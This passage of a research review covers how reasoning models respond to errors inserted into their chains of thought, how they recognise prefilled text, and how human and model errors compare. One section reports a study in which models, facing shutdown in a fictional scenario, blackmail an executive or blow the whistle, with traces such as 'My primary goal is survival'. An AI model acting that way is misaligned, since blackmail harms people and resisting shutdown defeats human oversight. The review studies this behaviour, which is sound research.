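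Researchers call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it, and off-policy if the model would have been unlikely to write it. A model continues from the same state whether it wrote "4 × 6 = 26" itself or an experimenter typed those characters in the same place. The objection to inserted errors is therefore that experimenters choose errors, and places for them, that don't match the errors models make.

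### Errors in unedited traces

Phan and colleagues also ran their four reasoning models on the original problems without inserting anything. They again checked the conclusion of the thinking separately from the final answer. The last column below is the third column divided by the second.

| Model and problems | Thinking wrong | Thinking wrong, answer right | Share of wrong thinking that ended in a right answer |
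|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, grade-school | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| R1 8B, grade-school | 17.5% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1 14B, grade-school | 7.3% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1 32B, grade-school | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| R1 8B, competition | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| R1 14B, competition | 4.5% | 0.4% | 9% |
| R1 32B, competition | 2.6% | 0.2% | 8% |

The models gave a right answer after reaching a wrong conclusion in their thinking in at most 1.9% of all runs. This understates how often they recovered, because most runs contained no wrong conclusion to recover from. When there was one, the models recovered up to 11% of the time. Some of these percentages rest on very few cases (0.2% of the 500 competition problems is one problem), but all are far below the rate after an inserted error, when each R1 model silently recovered in at least 55% of grade-school runs.

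Phan and colleagues conclude that the models don't use their hidden ability to find errors unless someone has inserted one. But the two sets of errors differ in other ways. The table includes only errors that lasted until the end of the thinking. If a model fixes its own error while thinking, its conclusion is right and the run counts as a success, so the models' own errors in the table are ones they had already failed to catch. The R1 models rarely corrected inserted errors in their thinking, so the inserted errors in the table include easy ones as well as hard ones.

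### Own errors fall on harder problems

Models also make most of their own errors on problems that are hard for them, while experimenters can insert errors into problems that a model solves easily. This difference in difficulty alone can make models recover much more often from inserted errors than from their own.

Suppose a model faces 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones. It makes an error on one of the easy problems and eight of the hard ones. Suppose also that after any error, its own or an inserted one, it works the problem out again and gets it right 95% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. Its recovery rate from its own errors is

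(1 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.10) / 9 ≈ 19%

If an experimenter inserts an error into all 100 problems, the rate is

(90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.10) / 100 ≈ 87%

This model treats the two kinds of error identically, yet it seems to recover from inserted errors more than four times as often.

The results from Phan and colleagues fit this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached the right conclusion on 82.5% of the unedited grade-school problems and silently recovered on 55% after an error was inserted, so every recovery could have come from a problem it could already solve. The same is true of the two larger R1 models.

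The cause of a model's own error, such as a misreading of the question, may still be present when the model tries again. A fair comparison of inserted errors with the model's own would use the same problems for both, and preferably the same step.

### Training on artificial errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of error more directly. They tried to teach three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to correct themselves when multiplying 4-digit numbers and solving 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, the researchers inserted between one and four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Training taught the models to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

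The training didn't help much. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication, and in Sudoku it rose by about 10 points in two models and not at all in the third.

To find out why, the researchers cut traces off right after the first error and had the trained models continue them. Some errors came from the program that generated the errors in the training data. Others came from a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions, so they were errors that a model of this kind makes naturally.

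| Model and task | Recognized artificial errors | Recognized model-made errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even when a model detected an error, it often failed to correct it. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the artificial errors but only 40% of the model-made ones. In a quarter of its failures on model-made errors, it repeated the same wrong step.

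The artificial errors in multiplication were realistic. Wu and colleagues collected 100 errors from each model and gave their program 10,000 attempts to reproduce each one, and it reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. They conclude that the artificial errors differ from the models' own in the context where they appear. The program inserted errors in random places, while a model makes them in particular situations. Learning to spot an error in one place did not teach the models to spot it where they were prone to make it.

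This may be the difficulty problem again, applied to a single step. A model that checks a sum by doing it again will miss the error if it gets the sum wrong both times. That explanation works less well for Sudoku, where Qwen2.5's recognition of errors fell furthest. The model can check a Sudoku move by looking for a repeated number, which is much easier than finding the move.

In either case, a model can catch almost all inserted errors and still miss most of the errors that arise in ordinary use. Theron's models stayed over 95% confident on average while making their own errors, which is consistent with this. However, these were all fairly small models, and Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches self-correction better because the model practices on its own errors.

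### Whether models disown inserted text

A model could also treat an inserted error differently because it recognizes that it didn't write the error. When experimenters forced a random word into Claude models' replies, the models usually disowned it. Later studies tested longer and more natural text.

G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and low when it puts most of the probability on one. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then ran each model on all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Most of the models had no reason to treat the other answers as wrong, so even ordinary text by another model seems to put a model in a slightly different state.

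In another test, researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to "think of a food" and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model was less certain about what came next than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. A version of the model that hadn't been trained as an assistant showed the opposite pattern, so the difference can't come only from the wording of the request. The assistant had apparently chosen a food before writing anything, and the inserted opening conflicted with that choice.

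The researchers then asked the model whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. After it had freely chosen a food, they replaced its stored activations for the request with those for "describe haggis". The model then tended to say that someone else had written its own opening, and the researchers produced such false alarms in all eight topics they tried. The reverse replacement made the model accept inserted openings as its own, though it had correctly flagged them before. The model must have been comparing the text with a plan stored at the request.

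The activations that tracked surprise played no part in this judgment. A model can therefore use one process to adjust its predictions after inserted text and another to report that the text was inserted. G. and Lindsey warn that behavior after inserted text is not the same as natural behavior.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the reaction changes what a model says next. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model always made the same choice. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply.

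When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted any of its text, it said yes in 9% to 35% of cases with inserted text, depending on where the text was, and never when the text was untouched. With inserted reasoning, it went back to its usual choice 49% of the time, and in about half of those cases it didn't identify the reasoning as foreign. In another 11% of cases, it identified the reasoning as foreign but followed it anyway. The researchers couldn't edit Claude's real hidden reasoning, so they used a visible block of text labeled as thinking.

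When a different model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much more likely to call it foreign, but not consistently more likely to resist it. Whether they resisted depended mainly on whether the text argued against their usual choice. By analogy, a model might return from 26 pens to the answer 38 because it strongly favors 38, without noticing the edit.

Models can also disown text because it is bad. In tests with coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. A model that disowns an inserted "4 × 6 = 26" might therefore also disown that error if it had made it.

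When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever said unprompted that the text was not theirs, and they rarely did. Inserted-error tests also just let the model continue, so its silence is weak evidence that it didn't register the edit. People who noticed that someone had swapped their photographs often didn't mention it either.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such reports may come from superficial cues in the text, and that behavior alone can't establish that a model is examining its internal states. The effect of rewording fits that view. For the inserted-error test, though, it makes little difference whether a model recognizes an edit by introspection or by the edit's style, because either could change how the model uses the text.

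### When the edit changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, looked for such a change inside GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model, as it added 3-digit numbers. To work out 111 + 435, the model adds 400, then 30, then 5. The researchers changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" and checked whether the model next wrote 641, which follows from the edit, or 541, the original result. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the edit 39% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it wrote the original about half the time.

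That could mean that the model hardly uses these numbers, or that it normally uses them but stops when one looks wrong. Kang and colleagues tested this by controlling the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one. They recorded the model's attention on 20 other problems with correct traces, then forced the same pattern while the model read an edited trace. They focused on the second addition, the step with the 30 in the example.

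| Attention while reading the edited trace | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Forced, from runs with edited traces | 14.7% |
| Forced, from runs with correct traces | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control showing that forcing attention alone doesn't make the model follow an edit. The model apparently relies heavily on the written number when the trace is correct and shifts its attention elsewhere when the number is wrong.

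In a second test, the researchers replaced activations at one layer at a time instead of changing the text. The model mostly followed changes made in the middle layers, but not those made earlier or later. One explanation is that the early layers check the text, and the result of that check determines what the model relies on. A change in the middle layers would come too late to be checked but early enough to affect the output.

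If this is right, u in the formula p = u(1 − c) is the rate at which a model uses *edited* traces, and it may use unedited traces much more. An unchanged answer is then weaker evidence that the model didn't use the original step. An answer that follows the edit is stronger evidence of use, because the model followed the edited number despite a tendency to avoid it.

Forcing a model's attention is also an unusual intervention, so 73.3% may not be the normal rate of use either. Kang and colleagues found similar but mostly weaker patterns at a few other steps. They also chose sums that the model may be able to do without using a trace, so when a number in the trace looks wrong, it could calculate the answer directly. On a harder problem, it might have to rely on the trace.

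### Letting the model write the step again

Resampling avoids foreign text altogether. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it to measure how much each sentence in a trace matters:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Remove the sentence, and let the model finish 100 times from the text before it.
3. From the second set, keep only the runs in which the new sentence means something different from the old one.
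4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

They call the result the sentence's counterfactual importance and write it as

D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

Here S is the original sentence, T is its replacement, and T ≉ S means that the two differ in meaning. A stands for the answers with the original sentence and A′ for the answers without it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they are the same. Suppose the model answers 38 in 90% of runs with the sentence and 60% without it, and otherwise answers 42. The sentence's importance is

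0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

The researchers applied this to a 14-billion-parameter R1 model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Both sets of runs start from the same question and text, and chance determines which sentence comes next, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain a difference between them.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the highest counterfactual importance, and calculations had less. But when the researchers interrupted the trace and demanded an immediate answer, much as Lanham and colleagues had done, calculations had the largest effect.

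The two results are compatible. If someone removes "4 × 6 = 24", the model will almost always calculate 24 again, so the answer doesn't change. The low score means the earlier text already made the calculation likely, but later steps may still depend completely on the 24.

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. This mistake is in the plan rather than the arithmetic, and few inserted-error tests use errors of this kind.

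### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can express the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is the number of rounds of removal before its idea stops reappearing. They remove the sentence, let the model continue, and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they remove it too and let the model continue from there. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only the runs in which the idea never returned.

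In one fictional scenario, an AI system learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. Their traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive. However, these sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, and the models' choices hardly changed without them (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the models worked out a plan mattered more.

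Resilience also matters for inserted errors, because a model that writes "4 × 6 = 24" again after the edit may still depend on that value.

### Edits in decisions and in mathematics

Macar and colleagues also compared the effects of on-policy and off-policy text. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that might discourage the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences and picked those with the intended meaning.

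The off-policy sentences had unstable effects on the final decision, mostly close to zero. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a trace matters, because the model treats them as errors to correct.

The sentences also differed in how well they fit the context. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere, while the model's own "However, that's speculative" responded to the idea just before it. A relevant objection should have more effect than a vague one, whoever writes it. In the blackmail scenario, the model immediately changed its plan after 62% to 65% of the off-policy sentences and 67% of the on-policy ones. But off-policy text often redirected the next few words without affecting the decision.

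In mathematics, the pattern was partly reversed. Handwritten sentences failed to have an immediate effect in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Most inserted-error tests use mathematics, so the weak effects that off-policy edits had on decisions may not carry over to those tests. But these sentences expressed things like doubt, not wrong numbers, so the results don't establish how a model treats a false sum.

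### Why researchers still insert errors

Inserting an error lets the experimenter choose the error and where it goes, which resampling doesn't allow. If a model writes 24 every time, resampling can't show what it would do with 26. When a new sample does differ, the plan, wording and number may all change together, and any of them could cause a different answer.

Surprise might make a model more or less likely to use the written number, but it can't explain why the answer moves from 42 to 44 when the edit changes from 26 to 27. Off-policy edits are therefore much better for showing that a model can use its trace than for measuring how often it normally does.

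### Combining the two methods

An experiment could keep this control and also include errors the model makes itself. The researcher would choose problems that the model solves only some of the time, then sample one step repeatedly to find the wrong values it actually writes. Suppose that in the pens problem it occasionally writes 28, but almost never 20. Both are wrong by 4. The researcher gives the model the same question and opening text each time, followed by one of four lines:

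| Next line | Would the model write it? | Answer if the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | Usually | 38 |
| 4 × 6 = 28 | Occasionally | 46 |
| 4 × 6 = 20 | Almost never | 30 |
| The right value in very odd wording | Almost never | 38 |

The model would complete each version 100 times, and a program would check the answers against the last column. If the model carries 28 and 20 forward equally often, inserted errors are a fair substitute for its own errors at that step. If it carries 28 forward more often, tests with unlikely errors understate how much the model relies on what it writes. The oddly worded line tests whether the model reacts to strangeness or to falsehood. If the model rechecks that line as often as it rechecks the 20, strangeness is probably enough to prompt a recheck.

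With an open model, the researcher can read the probability of each wrong value and test errors ranging from likely to unlikely without waiting for rare ones to appear. Some of the errors should still come from the model's own samples, because a high probability may not be enough to make an inserted error behave like a natural one. Macar and colleagues found that sentences chosen using the model's probabilities had less effect than sentences the model had written itself.

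## How far human error patterns can guide conclusions about models

People and models react to errors in several similar ways. These similarities can suggest what to test in models, but two systems can show the same pattern for different reasons.

| Pattern | In people | In models | What the likeness supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large errors caught more often | Solvers noticed errors mostly through extreme values | Three models recovered more often from a number 101 too high than from one 1 too high | Similar behavior, possibly a similar check for plausibility |
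| Extra time or text after an error | People respond more slowly | Most reasoning models write more | Similar behavior only |
| Reports that differ from internal signals | Typists took the blame for errors, but their fingers didn't slow | Stated confidence stayed high when activations indicated an error | Partly separate detection and reporting in both, but not the same mechanism |
| Acceptance of altered output | Students accepted words added to their saved lists | Models often calculate from altered numbers | Similar behavior only |

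A plausibility check needs only the question and some general knowledge, which both people and models have. But the models Yee and colleagues tested may have stopped relying on the trace instead of correcting the number, and error size made almost no difference in Gemma 2 9B. Some models may check plausibility much as people do, but the evidence doesn't show that models in general do.

The extra time a person takes and the extra text a model writes are only loosely comparable. A person can stop and think without writing anything, while a model runs every token through the same number of layers and can take longer only by writing more. Surprise alone can also slow a person down, and it can lengthen a model's reasoning, as irrelevant paragraphs did in tests by von Recum and colleagues.

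The strongest case that people and models are organized similarly is that in both, reports can differ from internal signals of error. But in Logan and Crump's study, the signal affected what typists did, whereas detecting an error in a model's activations with a classifier doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when their reasoning has been altered. They took reasoning traces from four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and changed half of them, for example by adding an irrelevant step or deleting the second half. The models were no better than chance at telling changed traces from intact ones without a warning, and only modestly better with one. People also became better at spotting added words once they knew their files could be wrong.

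The models detected changes in another model's trace about as well as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were recognizing odd reasoning in general. People seem to have compared the file with what they remembered, so a warning probably helps people and models for different reasons. Outsiders can't edit the reasoning of the strongest commercial models, so the researchers couldn't test those models.

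### Memory and speech

A model whose written reasoning has been edited has only the text to go on, whereas a typist can feel which key she pressed, and a person who has worked out that there are 24 pens may remember that number after someone changes it to 26 on the page.

The rate at which people carry altered values forward is a poor estimate of the rate to expect in models, because people may remember the original value. A person who continues from the altered 26 has either forgotten the original 24 or trusted the page over her memory. A person who returns to 24 may have remembered it, while a model that does so must have worked it out again.

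A person who takes over a stranger's half-finished calculation is a better comparison for a model. Like the model, she has only the question and the work on the page, although she can remember what she has read once she starts.

Speech also differs from a written trace in that it may report thinking that has already happened. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether speaking affects how people solve problems. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 played without being asked to talk. On the same problems, people who thought aloud succeeded in 49% of trials and the others in 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud made people about seven seconds slower, but it didn't detectably change which problems they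 found hard.

People evidently didn't need to speak to solve these problems, but the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained to multiply failed completely on larger products when it had to answer without writing its steps. The comparison is imperfect because all the players entered equations on a screen and may have used them as a written record. The inserted-error test has no direct counterpart for speech, because an experimenter who altered a recording of someone's speech would not expect the speaker's answer to change.

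### Can people describe their own thinking?

Even if speech reports earlier thinking, the report may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people choose a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only when it happens to be the real one.

In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had chosen freely to do so tended to move toward the position they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these people gave their new opinion as the old one and could not report that it had changed.

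In another experiment, people agreed to a second series of electric shocks after hearing either a good reason or a poor one. Those who heard the poor reason learned faster during the shocks and showed weaker skin responses, as if the shocks hurt less. But they didn't describe the shocks as significantly less painful.

Ericsson and Simon reply that people's reports of their thinking go wrong when researchers ask for information that people never attended to. They distinguish between saying words already in mind, putting an image or other nonverbal thought into words, and selecting or explaining thoughts to meet a request. Explaining often requires people to infer what they did. Delayed reports also leave out details that people have forgotten, and practiced steps become automatic and leave little to report.

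They also don't treat a person's report of her thinking as a direct observation of it. A person who says only that she used subgoals may be guessing, but she is more likely to be remembering them if she immediately names particular subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence.

The two sides of this dispute are closer than Hurlburt (1990) suggests in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, which treats it as typical of polarized views on introspection. Both expect people to give unreliable answers when asked afterward why they did something, and most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from such answers. The two sides disagree more about whether people ever remember their thought processes or always infer them.

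A model explaining an answer it has already given is in a similar position to the people Nisbett and Wilson describe. Nisbett and Wilson predict that people will report a cause accurately when it is noticeable and plausible. Similarly, the larger model that Hao and colleagues tested usually cited a planted reason when it sounded sensible. This shows only a similarity in behavior, since a model could give a plausible reason without anything like a person's theory of why people act.

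A trace that a model writes before its answer is more like thinking aloud. But Ericsson and Simon's argument for trusting think-aloud reports doesn't apply to it, because that argument depends on the speaker already having the thought in short-term memory.

### What wrong reasoning looks like

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared human and model traces on the same 30 problems. They collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud and 450 traces from 15 models. GPT-4.1 scored each one for 28 features of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length. These are three of the results:

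| Feature | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking of steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Li and colleagues conclude that failure is easier to see in human reasoning traces than in those of models. People usually sounded less coherent when they went wrong, while models that went wrong were almost as coherent as models that succeeded. People spent 25% of their reasoning on monitoring themselves when they failed, compared with 17% when they succeeded. Some remarked that they were not good at this type of problem.

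The table suggests that models' traces also show signs of failure. Models checked their steps much less in wrong traces than in right ones, and the gap was larger than in people. However, a reader is less likely to notice a missing check than a confused argument.

Coherence also can't show whether a model used its trace. When an error propagates, every later step follows from the one before, so the model may have relied throughout on a trace that is perfectly coherent but wrong.

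Some of the difference between people and models may come from comparing speech with written text. Speakers leave out steps they find obvious, and a transcript of hesitant speech may look less coherent than the thinking behind it. Some problems also had no single right answer. For these, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare each response with one written by Claude, so a response marked wrong may only have differed from Claude's.

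### The ideal of a causal chain

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, compared models with an ideal human solver, for whom the instruction produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. They tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on six tasks. To see whether the written reasoning affected the answer, they supplied correct reasoning or put errors into the model's own. To see whether the instruction directly affected the answer, they kept the reasoning fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a hint toward a wrong answer.

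| Pattern | What affected the answer | Combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The trace only | 4 |
| Common cause | The instruction only | 5 |
| Full connection | Both | 10 |
| Isolation | Neither | 5 |

GPT-3.5 fell into different categories on different tasks. On grade-school word problems, random numbers in the trace cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while a misleading hint made almost no difference. When it added long numbers, random numbers lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, but a hint lowered it to 22.8%. On addition, about 65% of GPT-3.5's incorrect traces and 74% of GPT-4's still led to right answers.

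These results are good evidence that the models often didn't need correct traces for addition. They are weaker evidence that the models differ from people, because Bao and colleagues didn't test people and instead took the human causal chain from earlier research on how rational people solve complex problems.

People don't always follow that chain. Participants in the experiments by Furst and Hitch and by Sackur and Dehaene seem to have used the original problem as well as their partial results. If people took the test that Bao and colleagues gave the models, many might also show an effect of both the instruction and the reasoning, which was the most common pattern in the models.

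The categories also depend on the number of questions, because the researchers counted only statistically significant effects. For GPT-3.5, a 2.5-point drop in accuracy caused by a hint didn't count on a logic task with 204 questions, but a 1.7-point drop did count on another logic task with 600. The instruction may therefore still slightly influence a model in the causal-chain category.

### Similar errors, different processes

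Researchers can compare the errors people and models make, rather than their traces, and try to infer what produced them. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes to complete. In one, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but both people and models often chose "warmer". For Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, the difficulty of different kinds of question correlated closely with their difficulty for people (0.89).

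The researchers then altered the activity of individual neurons in models. Neurons that responded to specific content, such as whether a scene mentioned a city or a painting, mattered more for human-like answers than neurons that responded to the abstract structure. Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also rely heavily on pattern matching.

This evidence is stronger than a comparison of errors alone, because it identifies something in the models that produces the similarity. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't directly probe how people represent the problems. More accurate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, also matched people less well. The experiment shows one way to produce human-like errors, but people may produce them differently.

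In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to work out the rule behind each error on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In these puzzles, a solver sees examples of one colored grid turning into another and applies the same rule to a new grid. A language model made small edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept any edited program that reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

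In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent wrong answer was to color the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Wrong rules like this were common in both people and models. In both, the programs that reproduced errors tended to be simpler than the correct program, even after the researchers adjusted for their method's bias toward shorter programs.

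People and models differed somewhat in which puzzles they solved and in the errors they made. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated only weakly between people and models (0.30 to 0.34), but more strongly between models (0.49 to 0.82). A classifier could partly tell human errors from model errors, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69, but it was not reliably better than chance for the two most accurate model set-ups. People more often left out a single drawing or coloring step, while models more often added an unnecessary arithmetic operation.

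LeGris and colleagues caution that these programs describe the final rule, not how someone arrived at it. They found programs for only about half of the human errors they examined, and the typical error they could explain fit two programs, so even the final rule is often uncertain. If either of two rules could have produced a person's wrong grid, a matching grid from a model is weak evidence that both used the same rule.

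### The same inserted errors for both

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a matched test by showing people and models the same faulty reasoning. Each of 800 people read one argument about whether the behavior in an illustrated scene was morally acceptable, and said whether the argument contained an error. Some arguments were sound, and others contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. Six models did much the same task.

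| Error in the argument | People who reported an error | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound arguments, so they detected fewer omissions than the table suggests. Park and colleagues propose a "shared mechanism" in which a reader has to notice that something is missing to find an omission. The students Allwood studied had the same difficulty with their own work and never noticed a step they had skipped.

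The difficulty of detecting omissions may come from the omissions themselves rather than from the readers, since a visible contradiction helps any reader more than a missing premise does, whatever the reader's internal workings. Models' detection of omissions also depended heavily on the instructions, rising from 31% to 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with no increase in false alarms.

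Napa and colleagues found that models could rarely locate a deleted step in their own traces, even when told that there was one. They were just as bad at locating a reworded step, which is still in the trace. The difficulty may therefore be that neither change makes the trace look wrong, rather than that a step is missing.

Participants in Park and colleagues' study reviewed someone else's argument but didn't have to use it to reach an answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly asks people to locate and classify single errors in models' solutions, including solutions to grade-school word problems, but not to continue the solutions. Von Recum and colleagues had models continue their own altered traces but didn't include people. No published experiment seems to have put the same errors into the unfinished work of both people and models and had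 them continue it.

### A matched experiment

Such an experiment would need problems that neither people nor models can reliably solve without writing anything down. The pens problem is too easy, but a chain of six or seven calculations might work. The researchers would first measure how often each person and model solves them without writing.

People would then type their steps into a computer. Partway through, the screen would go dark for 30 seconds while they counted backward, as in the experiment with saved word lists. When it came back on, one number would be different and they would continue from there. The model would receive the same partial solution, with the same change, as the beginning of its own reply. Other groups would start from someone else's work:

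| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No written record | What each can do without one |
| Own record, unchanged | Ordinary accuracy |
| Own record, one number changed | Reliance on the record when the solver may remember the original |
| Someone else's record, same change | Reliance on the record without such a memory |
| Own record, same change, question hidden | Recovery from the record or memory alone |

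Suppose 60% of people who continue a stranger's work give the answer implied by the changed number, but only 35% of people who continue their own work do. The 25-point difference would roughly estimate how much memory protects people from being misled by the changed number. For a model, it should matter less whether the trace is its own or another model's, unless writing style has an effect.

People may also trust a stranger less than themselves, as participants did when Trouche and colleagues presented the participants' own arguments as someone else's. This would hide some of the effect of memory. Researchers could measure the difference in trust by checking how often each group needlessly recalculates a correct number.

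Half of the inserted errors should be ones that people made on these problems, and half should be ones that models made. Silver and colleagues warn that a model may find it artificially easy to recover from errors it would have been unlikely to write. People might also find a typical model error easier to spot than one of their own. The set should include small and large errors, and some records should contain only a harmless rewording.

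A program would score the answers. Some people would think aloud and others would work silently, to check whether talking affected recovery. Before explaining the trick, the researchers would ask whether people had noticed anything.

Language models have made recordings much faster and cheaper to analyze. Two of the researchers in the Game of 24 study took an average of more than eight hours to code 50 trials, while a language model coded all 4,947 usable trials in under two hours for 74 dollars. The model agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other, so people should still check a sample. Wurgaft and colleagues also had to discard 1,240 of their 6,400 trials because people had said nothing relevant.

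If people and models recovered at the same rates, this would show only that they behave alike. To test whether both were reading the changed number, researchers could cover it on a person's screen and block the model's attention to its tokens just before the next step. If people and models then stopped following the change, both had probably been taking the value from the record.
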